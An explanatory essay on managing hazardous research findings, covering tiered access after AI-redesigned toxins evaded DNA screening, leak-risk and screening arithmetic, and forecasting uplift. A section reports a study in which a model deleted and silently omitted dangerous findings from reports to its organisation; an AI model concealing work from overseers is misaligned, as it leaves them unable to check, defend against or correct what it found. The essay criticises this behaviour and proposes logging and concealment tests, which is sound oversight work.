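One adaptation is to publish a danger together with a way to counter it. In 2014, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues described how CRISPR gene editing could produce a *gene drive*, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population, and proposed ways to reverse an unwanted drive or protect a population from it. Nobody had yet published a working CRISPR gene drive. Gene drives suit this approach because they take many generations to spread, which gives defenders time to respond that they wouldn't have with a fast-spreading human virus.

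Researchers can also delay publishing a finding until they know of a defence. A defence may already exist, as it did for botulinum toxin "type H", so whoever holds the finding should give it to people who can test existing defences instead of waiting for someone to invent a new one.

For chemistry, the OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty's oversight body, is an obvious recipient of a disclosure, since it works with laboratories that can identify such weapons. A fix might be a detection method, treatment advice for hospitals and an entry on the treaty's list of controlled chemicals. None of these necessarily requires publishing how to make the compound, although listing it reveals its structure or chemical family.

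Without a deadline for disclosure, governments can stay silent about a hazard even after its details are public, as happened with Novichok nerve agents. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published the agents' structures in a 2008 book. In a 2009 cable, later leaked, the US State Department told its diplomats to avoid discussing the book. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals only in 2019, a year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. The treaty already banned their use as weapons, and listing them earlier might not have prevented the attack. But once the structures were in print, official silence could do little to keep them from attackers.

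The main objection to a deadline in biology is that a defence may be impossible to prepare in time. If a method for making a pathogen were published after 90 days, the public would bear the risk, and there is no slow vendor to punish. If the formula for software deadlines is applied here, almost every discovery would still lack a defence at the deadline (*f* close to 1) and would stay dangerous for years (*u* very large), while the threat of publication would barely speed up a vaccine (*s* close to zero). With these values, the deadline would do more harm than good even if publication made an attack only slightly more likely.

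This is a good reason not to publish automatically, but the custodian still needs a date to reconsider. By then, a defence may exist, another group may have published the finding, or tests may have shown it to be wrong. If none of these has happened, the custodian can keep the method secret, but someone independent should confirm that the secrecy still protects people. The review should also cover what the recipients have done since they were told. If a health agency has known about the hazard for a year and nobody has started work on a treatment, publishing the method wouldn't help, but telling the people who control the agency's budget might.

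## Who should see a finding that is kept from the public?

The people who must prepare a defence while a finding stays secret usually need to know something about it. *Tiered disclosure* gives different groups different amounts of detail, depending on what they need and how carefully they have been vetted. The fullest example in biology began at Microsoft in October 2023, with a weakness in the checks that stop people from ordering dangerous DNA.

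Companies that make DNA to order run software that looks for dangerous sequences. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign ricin, a poison, so that the software no longer recognised it. Thousands of redesigned versions got past the software at two large manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies.

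### Repairs before publication

Microsoft privately told a few trusted contacts, including White House officials, and then worked on fixes with screening companies and biosecurity groups. Wittmann said in a Microsoft podcast that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. The team then tested the software more widely on about 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 toxins and viral proteins.

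Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Science*, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Before the repairs, detection varied widely between tools, and some flagged almost none of the versions most likely to work like the original proteins. Khan and Thorat (2026) report in *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* that the tools flagged 97% of these versions after the repairs.

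The remaining 3% may be less dangerous than it sounds, because the team judged the redesigned proteins only by computer. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the AI tools may not yet be good enough to make a protein that both works and gets past the repaired software.

In July 2024, after ten months of confidential work, the team told the rest of the industry through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 members in ten countries. The team posted a public preprint in December and published the *Science* paper in October 2025. Wittmann said the team spent at least a year and a half deciding what to publish, far longer than the first repair had taken.

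### Three restricted tiers

The experts the team consulted disagreed about how much to publish, and the journal's reviewers asked for some of the details the authors had left out. The authors then compared each item with what an attacker could already do using public tools. This is a test of uplift, and it led them to publish a good deal that the preprint had omitted. They restricted three sets of material, each more useful to an attacker than the one before:

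1. the redesigned protein sequences;
2. the same sequences, with a record of which ones the software had caught;
3. the computer code, for people who want to repeat the work or build better screening.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds this material. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how people apply for access. Applicants give their identity, their affiliation and how they intend to use the data. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request and decides whether to grant it. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive.

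The scheme is based on the presumption that most applicants should get in. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, told the podcast that someone without a recognised institution can still apply if they explain why. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can challenge.

IBBIS can release material to everyone once the risk subsides. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation takes over. Microsoft has paid for an endowment to keep the scheme running indefinitely. Microsoft doesn't mention an expiry date for an individual's access in its description, though the signed agreements may set one.

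Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally accepted tiered access for an information hazard. No such system existed for the H5N1 papers in 2012. The lenient vetting suits the modest help to attackers that Alexanian describes, since a capable attacker could reproduce much of the withheld material with public tools. A custodian should vet more strictly when attackers could not get the finding elsewhere.

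### Grading data and tools in advance

The IBBIS tiers cover one set of findings that the authors already understood. Several proposals from 2026 would instead set access rules by category, before anyone knows what a particular user or model will discover.

One proposal sorts pathogen data into five *Biosecurity Data Levels* by how much the data could help an AI model gain dangerous abilities, such as predicting more transmissible variants of a pandemic pathogen. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, would grade the tools instead. They argue that managed access lets a tool's operator oversee how people use it, as well as keep some people out.

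EBRC (2026), a research consortium for engineering biology, wants the US government to build shared infrastructure for biological data. It says American data sits in separate systems that don't work together, so it proposes making most data easier to use while securing the sensitive part. Scientists may accept restrictions more readily if they also get better access to everything else.

These proposals would reduce the number of hazardous findings, but they don't settle who should see one that arises anyway. A model can produce hazards that were missing from its training data, as MegaSyn did. A custodian could use the levels as a starting point for grading its findings. More levels would let it grade findings more precisely, but each one adds a boundary for reviewers to argue over. *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis* describes seven levels for data about human subjects.

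### What to ask a recipient

A custodian should first ask what defensive work a recipient could do only with the finding. Most DNA companies, for example, needed repaired software, not the redesigned sequences. Defenders can sometimes use a finding without seeing it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes SecureDNA, which compares encrypted orders with an encrypted list of hazards. The company running the check never sees the list, and nobody can search it for ideas.

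Khan and Thorat warn that DNA companies often cannot reliably verify what customers say about themselves. IBBIS modelled its procedure partly on these companies' customer checks, so it could have the same weakness unless its committee verifies the answers independently.

Other schemes have stricter requirements. FaceBase, a database on how the face develops, accepts applications only from permanent senior staff with an institutional email address, according to its *Required Credentials to Submit a Request for Controlled-Access Data*. Postdoctoral researchers and graduate students cannot apply. Australia runs government background checks on people authorised to see sensitive information about the most dangerous biological agents. According to the Australian CDC's *SSBA Fact Sheet 11* (2026), approved people without that authorisation may see the information only while an authorised person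 keeps them in sight.

The recipient's institution must also be able to protect the finding. The Australian CDC's *SSBA Fact Sheet 10* (2026) recommends a stand-alone computer, individual log-ins and locked storage for portable drives. It also tells institutions to avoid unnecessary copies, track any they do make if needed, and destroy them when they are no longer needed.

Tracking copies helps to limit onward sharing. A non-disclosure agreement is not enough because it binds only the people who agree to it, as the leak of Ralph Merkle's cipher paper showed. The custodian should therefore approve named people and require a new application for each colleague they want to tell. It should also specify which AI systems they may use with the finding. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI scientists lack safe institutional arrangements for exchanging insights drawn from sensitive data.

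Access should expire when the defensive work ends. An expiry date works fairly well for thousands of sequences or a large program, which nobody can memorise, but people will still remember an idea after their access ends. The custodian can let recipients work with data and code on the custodian's computers instead of giving them copies. Statistical agencies already do something similar with confidential records.

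Biohub's *Request for Research Access* says that reviewing a request to work with restricted biological sequences may take up to 30 days. A hospital facing an unfamiliar poison can't wait that long, so a custodian should vet some doctors, laboratories and health officials before it has a finding to share.

### How the risk of a leak grows

Suppose *n* people receive a finding, and each has an independent chance *p* of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is

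1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the finding each year, the chance of a leak within a year is about 10% with ten recipients and 39% with fifty. Over five years, it rises to about 39% with ten and 92% with fifty. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real rate.

Tiers reduce this risk by limiting who gets the most dangerous material. If fifty people learn that a weakness exists but only five receive the code, the chance that the code leaks in a year is about 5%. The other 45 can still reveal that the weakness exists, which may be enough to start attackers searching for it.

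Some recipients are more likely to leak a finding than others. If nine recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking it and a tenth has a 10% chance, the overall chance of a leak is about 11%. Removing the tenth reduces it to 0.9%, while making the other nine safer would barely change it. A custodian should therefore spend more effort on finding the weakest recipient than on keeping the list to a round number. The custodian also has to count everyone who can open the file, since one recipient may be a company where thirty employees have access.

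Leaks are not independent either. If the only danger is a 1% chance that someone breaks into a server all the recipients share, the total risk is 1% however many people use it. If ten recipients each have a separate 1% chance of leaking the finding, the total risk is about 10%, and sharing a server with a 5% chance of a break-in raises it to about 14%. Recipients also talk to one another, and each may be less careful after hearing that others have already disclosed the finding.

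### Insiders, outsiders and attackers

Early recipients may gain a commercial advantage. Several of the *Science* paper's authors worked for companies that sell DNA or screening software, and they knew about the weakness months before most of their competitors. James Diggans, a Twist vice president who also chairs the industry consortium, says the other members were grateful to receive a ready-made solution. He is not a neutral witness, but there is no evidence that the early recipients exploited their early knowledge.

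Some head start is unavoidable because somebody has to test the repair. The cryptographers who saw Anthropic's lattice papers two weeks early also had a head start. A custodian can limit the advantage by giving all competitors the repair on the same day and forbidding early recipients to advertise it.

Poorer countries may be left out, even if nobody intends to exclude them. US rules for human genetic data show how. UCSD's *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests* says that since January 2025, researchers have had to keep such data on computers that meet a federal security standard, and the university can't approve a request until they do. A well-funded university can afford this more easily than a small laboratory. Database software such as BioShare can also automatically reject users from countries the US government considers a concern.

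Those rules protect privacy and national security, but similar ones for pathogens could exclude the laboratories closest to an outbreak. The custodian could pay for secure equipment at those laboratories or let them use its own remotely. It could also give them the defence without the finding, as IBBIS does with its free screening software. Sharing only the defence protects people, but it leaves local scientists relying on foreign experts to tell them how serious the danger is.

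The most serious objection is that a vetted user may be the attacker. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army anthrax researcher, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove the case. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was a trusted physicist at Los Alamos. Both men would probably have passed a test based on seniority and a respected employer.

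Vetting therefore can't be the only protection. A custodian can require two people to be present when anyone opens the most dangerous material, record every use, and make each copy slightly different to trace leaks. These measures deter people who fear getting caught, but do little against someone who is willing to be caught or needs to see the finding only once. If one such person could cause a catastrophe, the custodian should share only the defence, or show the finding to very few people.

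### Has managed access worked?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of how many people have applied to IBBIS, how many it has refused, or whether any of the data has leaked.

The only clear sign of further use is *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a July study of screening software that withholds its supplementary data and directs requests to IBBIS. Alexanian and Horvitz, two of the scheme's creators, are among its authors, so it isn't evidence that outsiders have adopted the scheme. Alexanian had said in the podcast that IBBIS was discussing similar arrangements with other researchers.

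The ten months before July 2024 are some evidence that a group can keep this kind of secret. Companies, nonprofits and officials all knew about the weakness, and no leak is publicly known, although, as with the H5N1 papers, the lack of a known incident proves little. They also all had reason to stay quiet until the repairs were ready, and a researcher who downloads the data years later may not feel the same urgency.

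Journals can't make managed access universal. The National Academies point out that authors can release AI models, code and data on almost any platform at any time. *Science* could insist on managed access only because the authors wanted to publish there.

IBBIS could publish yearly totals of applications, refusals and known breaches without revealing any of the data. It could also hire people to apply under false identities, which would expose weak vetting before a real attacker did. Khan and Thorat recommend this kind of test for DNA companies' customer checks.

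## Who can review findings that arrive by the thousand?

Someone has to recognise that a finding is hazardous before a custodian can decide who should see it. Microsoft's researchers spent at least a year and a half deciding what to publish about a single weakness. An AI can now produce hundreds of results in a few weeks, and few people are qualified to read them.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

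On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. So OpenAI had already sorted the output, but by importance rather than hazard.

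OpenAI checked some results much more thoroughly than others. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that only 127 of the 372 results came with a formal proof that a computer could check, and that many papers ran to over 100 pages. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the formalised share at about 42% rather than 34%, perhaps because OpenAI kept adding proofs. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 papers make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that figure doesn't show how many errors remain.

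The blogger thezvi (2026) argues in *New Math from OpenAI* that the checking must have been fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post on the science blog collection Planet Musings (2026), doubts that the world has enough experts to verify all the papers. Both may be right, since a claim about a famous problem attracts readers, but one about an obscure problem may get none.

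None of these accounts describes a check for possible misuse before publication, though OpenAI may have made one privately. Most pure mathematics has no obvious harmful use, but the release included number theory and new results about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and encryption depends on both. Formal proofs can't replace a hazard check, because they confirm that an argument is valid, and a valid method for breaking a cipher is more dangerous than a flawed one.

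### What mathematicians asked for

OpenAI consulted a new advisory group of nine mathematicians. The group had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. But OpenAI did not release its prompts or the computing time for each problem, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes.

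The advice suits ordinary results, because other people need details such as the prompt and computing cost to judge a claim. A hazardous result would need an exception to most of the advice. Publishing quickly leaves little time for review, and an attacker could use the same details to repeat the work and budget for it.

Other mathematicians objected to the volume. Mediafax reported in *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* that the Association for Human Mathematics called the release of over 700 files at once a show of power rather than scholarship, and asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI. Strassler feared that tens of thousands of such papers a month would bring the mathematical sciences to a halt. In late October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard and recommended changes to how departments review research and hire. The organisers concede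 in their summary on Planet Musings that many of these changes may temporarily add to professors' work.

These proposals are about understanding and careers, but a hazard review would compete for the same experts. For example, the number theorists who can check a proof are also among the few people who can tell whether it threatens a cipher.

### Why rare hazards overwhelm a screen

The obvious answer is to let software read everything and pass the worrying findings to people. Suppose an oracle produces 10,000 findings and 10 are hazardous. The screen has a *sensitivity* of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of hazardous findings, and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning that it clears 95% of harmless ones. It flags about

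0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 509

findings, of which 9 or 10 are hazardous. A custodian that withheld everything the screen flagged would hide more than 50 harmless results for each hazardous one. The screen also has a 40% chance of missing at least one hazard.

Someone therefore has to read the 509 flags. If an expert spends four hours on each, the job takes 2,036 hours, which is more than a working year for one person. Four hours is optimistic for a 100-page proof. At a week each, the flags would take one expert about 11 years.

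The custodian can adjust the screen, but it has to trade missed hazards against expert time.

| Method | Findings for experts to read | Chance of missing at least one hazard | Hours at four per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, 95% sensitivity and specificity | 509 | 40% | 2,036 |
| One screen, 99% sensitivity and 80% specificity | 2,008 | 10% | 8,032 |
| Two 95% screens, experts read only what both flag | 34 | 64% | 136 |
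| No screen | 10,000 | Depends on the experts | 40,000 |

The two-screen option reduces review work, but it will probably miss a hazard. The savings in the table also depend on the screens making independent mistakes. Two models trained on similar text would raise many of the same false alarms, so the second would save less work than the table shows.

All these figures are illustrative, and a custodian would struggle to replace them with real ones. If a screen caught all of 10 known hazards in a test, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. Engineers can write more test cases, but these will tend to resemble known hazards.

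### How people have handled large volumes

Journals have screened papers for biological hazards by topic, with far fewer false alarms. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) describes the system at the American Society for Microbiology, whose journals received 13,929 manuscripts in 2002. Editors looked more closely at the 313 that concerned agents on a government list and sent two to the full publications board.

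This is a manageable amount of work, but a list catches only what its writers expected. In 2001, one of the society's journals published an Australian experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. The paper alarmed biosecurity experts because mousepox is related to smallpox, but a list of human pathogens would have missed it because mousepox does not infect people.

David Resnik and colleagues surveyed journal editors for *Dual-Use Review Policies of Biomedical Research Journals* (2011) and found that fewer than 8% of the 155 journals that replied had a written policy for reviewing dual-use research. Review by a specialist committee can take months, as it did when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) considered the two H5N1 papers.

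Government secrecy operates on a much larger scale. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors the US classification system, reported about 73,000 original decisions to make something secret in fiscal year 2012. It also reported about 95 million *derivative* decisions, in which officials applied an earlier ruling or a guide to new material. A careful judgement written into a good guide can settle more than a thousand routine ones, but a mistake in it is repeated just as widely.

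Reviewers sometimes withhold records that should be public and release records that should be secret. In 2006, the Information Security Oversight Office examined a sample of 1,353 records that agencies had pulled from the open shelves of the National Archives. It found that 64% clearly met the standard for secrecy, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were doubtful. Separately, the Department of Energy searched more than 200 million pages of supposedly declassified records for nuclear secrets that other agencies had released by mistake. Secrecy News reported that the department found about 6,600 pages containing such secrets, or roughly 1 in 30,000, at a cost of about $3,300 each.

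### A workable sequence

A custodian could combine these methods in five stages:

1. *Sorting by topic.* A written guide, like those the Manhattan Project's reviewers used, sends results in low-risk fields towards release and the rest to screening. A person looks at anything that fits no topic, since mousepox would have been such a case.
2. *Automated screening.* Software examines the riskier topics and gives a reason for each flag, so that an expert can dismiss a poor one quickly. The custodian sets it to flag too much, because experts can correct a false alarm but never see a hazard it clears.
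3. *Expert review.* Two specialists separately judge how much uplift a flagged finding would give an attacker, then recommend how much to release and to whom. If they disagree, a third decides.
4. *Appeal.* Researchers who want a finding released can take the case to people who had no part in the decision. A reviewer who thinks that a cleared finding is dangerous can do the same.
5. *Audit.* Someone outside the process later re-examines cleared findings and corrects the guide if it let a hazard through.

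The US government's experience suggests that appeals can change classification decisions. An interagency panel that hears appeals about classified documents has released at least some additional text in most of the cases it has decided. People probably appeal when they expect to win, so this doesn't measure how often agencies are wrong in general, but it does show that a second group of cleared officials reviewing the same documents often disagrees with the first.

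If one hazard remains among 9,491 cleared findings, a random audit of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including it. The custodian would do better to screen the whole archive again whenever it changes the guide or gets a better tool. By then it may have published the hazardous finding and could only warn defenders. Holding cleared findings for a few weeks before release would give the auditors some chance of catching a hazard before it is published.

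The sequence also fails if findings arrive faster than experts can read them. Suppose an oracle produces 10,000 findings a month, and the first screen in the table sends 509 to reviewers. At four hours per finding, a single reading of each would take 2,036 hours, or about 14 people working full-time, and a second reading would double that. A custodian without enough reviewers will be tempted to raise the threshold for a flag until the backlog is gone. It should instead delay publication or ask the oracle fewer questions in hazardous fields.

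### Harmless separately, dangerous together

Reviewers who judge findings one at a time can approve every part of a hazard. To address this *compilation* problem in US classification, Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that merits secrecy and that no single item reveals.

In cryptography, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller showed in 1976 that anyone who could quickly solve a problem called order-finding could also quickly factor large numbers. Nobody knew a fast way to solve order-finding, and RSA, which depends on factoring being hard, did not appear until the following year, so a reviewer would have been right to clear his paper. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve order-finding quickly. Together, the two results made RSA vulnerable to any large enough quantum computer.

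Shor knew that order-finding led to factoring, but published findings can also combine in ways that nobody has noticed. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson pointed out that fish oil made blood less viscous in some medical studies, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation to the fingers. Hardly anyone had connected the two findings, and Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment. A later trial found that it helped some patients. An attacker with a capable AI could search for harmful combinations in the same way.

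Checking every combination is hopeless for people. The number of pairs among *N* findings is

*N*(*N* − 1) / 2,

which is 260,281 for OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and about 50 million for 10,000 findings. If only one pair in a million were hazardous, 10,000 findings would still contain about 50 such pairs. Published papers and other companies' results add many more.

Reviewers can instead work backwards from the harm. For each serious hazard, they list the steps that nobody yet knows how to do and ask whether a new finding supplies one. This needs far fewer comparisons, though it misses hazards that nobody has imagined. The list would also be valuable to an attacker. Showing each reviewer only one field's part of it, as the Manhattan Project did with its classification guides, would hide any combination that spans two fields. A custodian probably needs a very small group that sees everything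 and specialists who report to that group.

If the group identifies a dangerous pair of findings before publication, it only has to withhold one of them. It should choose the one that science can more easily do without and that others are less likely to find soon.

### Can the model review itself?

Only software can practically compare millions of pairs, and the model that made the findings has more information about them than anyone else. But a serious drawback of using it as a reviewer is that the custodian may learn about a finding only if the model's output includes it.

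In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested what models do with a dangerous discovery. They told GPT-5.6, Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 that each was an autonomous research agent with a verified result that no human could find in a lifetime. Each model had to send its organisation a progress report and could send no other message. The prompt mentioned that such reports often leaked to the military.

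The scenarios came from mathematics, biology and physics. Each presented one main finding alongside two or three routine ones from the same field. The main finding was either a dual-use result or a control, and the routine findings stayed the same in both versions. The prompt never described any finding as dangerous. For example, it might state only that the model had proved a fast way to factor numbers and checked it on large inputs. The model would then have to work out that this would break RSA.

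GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of episodes, it both deleted the finding and left it out of the report. In one of these, it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, then read the other files and reported only the routine results. In another episode, it reported the factoring result and recommended treating it as a top priority. The other three models rarely deleted the finding, and when they did, they always reported it.

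This informal study, posted on the forum LessWrong, shows that a widely used model can conceal findings without being instructed to, and that models differ greatly in this respect. But a custodian can't use its figures to estimate how often GPT-5.6 would conceal a real finding in ordinary work. The discoveries were invented, the warning about military leaks gave an unusually strong reason to hide them, and a model may behave differently if a scenario looks like a test.

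One could defend the deletions because omitting a finding may be safest if the report really will leak. People also admire scientists who have kept dangerous results quiet. Kezin and colleagues mention Leo Szilard, who filed a secret patent on the nuclear chain reaction. But Szilard kept a record, and Fermi could have refused his later request to withhold the graphite measurement.

Silent deletion gives the custodian no such choice. It can't prepare a defence, consult an expert or check whether the finding is true, because it doesn't know there was a finding. If another model makes the same discovery, the custodian has lost the time it could have used to prepare. The custodian's records will also make the oracle look safer than it is, so the custodian may give it harder problems or relax the screening.

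The custodian also couldn't tell why a result was missing, because a model that hid a finding to prevent a war would leave the same gap in the record as one that hid evidence of its own mistakes.

Even a true oracle, which can't delete files, can leave something out of an answer. The custodian can guard against both deletion and omission by having separate software save the model's working and results to a log that the model can't change. Another system, preferably from a different developer, then compares the log with the report and sends any unexplained omission to a person. The model can still recommend withholding a finding from a report that might leak, as long as it tells someone at the custodian that the finding exists.

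This fails if the model never writes the finding down, so the custodian should also test for concealment. The custodian can plant invented hazards among real results, much as Kezin and colleagues did, and count how many reach the reviewers.

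## Could the AI forecast the harm and rediscovery of its own findings?

A model that reliably reports its dangerous findings could also help the custodian decide what to do with them. Before releasing a finding, the custodian could ask the oracle three questions:

1. How much would this raise an attacker's chance of success?
2. How soon would someone else reach it?
3. How soon could a defence be ready?

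Designs like Scientist AI attach probabilities to their answers, so the custodian could use the forecasts directly in a calculation. The oracle could also make these forecasts for thousands of findings, far more than human experts could assess.

### A rule for withholding

Let *h* be the expected harm from publishing before a defence exists, *q* the chance that someone else makes the discovery before then, *b* the cost of each month of secrecy, and *T* the number of months until the defence is ready. Withholding pays when

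(1 − *q*)*h* > *bT*.

Suppose *h* is 100, *b* is 3 and the defence will take 12 months. If *q* is 0.4, withholding prevents harm of 60 but causes a loss of 36. If *q* is 0.7, it prevents harm of only 30 for the same loss, so the custodian should publish. The harm prevented equals the loss when *q* is 0.64.

The rule treats rediscovery as no better than publication, although the second discoverer may also keep quiet, and an attacker who starts ten months later has less time before the defence arrives. It assumes that the defence works completely and that secrecy doesn't slow it down. It omits leaks, unless the custodian counts them in *q*, and the option of sharing the finding with a few defenders, which might shorten *T*.

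The rule also counts the harm of all 12 months of secrecy, even if another laboratory publishes after three. If the rate of rediscovery is constant and whoever rediscovers the finding publishes it, a *q* of 0.7 means the secret lasts about seven months on average. The harm of secrecy is then about 21, so withholding is the better choice after all. A slower defence weakens the case for withholding, because it adds to the harm of secrecy and gives rivals longer to catch up.

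| Example | Harm prevented | Cost | Withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.4, defence in 12 months | 60 | 36 | Yes |
| *q* = 0.7, defence in 12 months | 30 | 36 | No |
| *q* = 0.7, but the cost ends if someone else publishes | 30 | About 21 | Yes |
| *q* = 0.4 in the first year, but the defence takes 24 months | 36 | 72 | No |

An error of half a percentage point in the uplift forecast can reverse the decision, because *h* depends on uplift. Suppose five groups would attempt an attack, the finding would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point, and each success would do 2,000 units of harm. Then *h* is 5 × 0.01 × 2,000 = 100. If the true uplift is half a point, *h* is 50, and withholding is the wrong choice even when *q* is 0.4, because it prevents a loss of 30 but causes a loss of 36.

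### Testing the oracle on past discoveries

Researchers can test forecasts of discovery by giving a model only the data available up to some date, then checking its predictions against what scientists found later. *Hakken* (2026) did this with cutoffs including 1990, 2000 and 2010. Its predictions became less accurate the further they were from the cutoff, at about the same rate whichever cutoff it used. That stability is encouraging, because a custodian could use past declines in accuracy to judge how far ahead to trust a forecast.

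*Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (Chang, Ondov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on about three million conclusions from biomedical papers. The pairs of biomedical terms it linked appeared in later research more often than those proposed by five other AI methods. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) tested its model on papers from October 2025, after the model's training data ended, but cautions that real validation requires waiting for future publications.

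A custodian needs a harder forecast, the date when someone else will make one particular finding. The test would have to include plausible findings that nobody went on to make, because otherwise a model that always answered "soon" would score well. Information from after the cutoff can also leak into the test. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives such leaks as one reason to distrust claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on questions already resolved. A model trained only on text from before 2010 might avoid the leak, but it would have learned from far less text than the custodian's oracle, so its score would be a poor guide to the oracle's.

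The custodian can avoid both problems by recording the oracle's forecasts now and later checking them against what happens. It would be able to check many forecasts about software flaws and mathematical results within months.

To score the forecasts, the custodian could use the *Brier score*. If the oracle gives an event a probability *p*, its score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The custodian averages this over many forecasts, and lower is better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that always answering 50% scores 0.25, and that the score rewards forecasters for giving their true probabilities.

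*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns that a low score can mislead unless it is compared with the score for always quoting how often such events happen. If one finding in 1,000 leads to an attack, a model that always answers 0% scores 0.001, which looks excellent even though the model has never identified a dangerous finding.

### How good are AI forecasters?

Between 2025 and 2026, AI systems caught up, or nearly caught up, with *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions who serve as the usual human standard. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 on the ForecastBench test, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters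 on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with an old human score. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this objection, but the institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time.

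Live contests don't have this problem. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the professionals still did better than every individual bot. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that an AI won a different Metaculus contest in September, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

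These forecasters often had help that an oracle would lack. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where the current price reflects what many traders believe. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten the price they were given. There is no market price for a secret finding. AI does well on ForecastBench's other questions, which also have no market price, but those questions draw on long series of public data.

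Forecasting rediscovery is even harder because rivals hide their progress. Someone who knew only about Anthropic's proof of Valiant's conjecture would probably not have guessed that OpenAI's proof would come six hours later.

### Measuring uplift without a forecast

Researchers can also measure uplift directly, by setting people a task and seeing whether they succeed. An early example, the Nth Country Experiment, tested whether young physicists could design an atomic bomb from public information. According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), two physicists started part-time at the Livermore weapons laboratory in May 1964, and a third joined the following year. They sent written requests for calculations and tests to senior staff, who stood in for a country's support teams and were not allowed to give hints.

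The physicists finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The State Department called the design "workable" in a notice published by the National Security Archive.

The experiment measured only the chance of success with what is already available, which is half of what's needed to calculate uplift. It suggests that a secret design would add little for a state with a few good physicists. But it had three participants and no comparison group with access to secrets. The physicists knew that a bomb could work, and could read two decades of research that the wartime scientists didn't have. They also didn't have to produce the nuclear material, which Frank treats as a separate major problem.

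They also forecast their own progress poorly. In late 1965 they expected to finish in "a month or two", but they took about another year.

A randomised trial can measure both halves, because participants are assigned the help at random. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that model the production of a virus, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and leading language models with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

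Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI seriously hindering people or more than doubling their success rate. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

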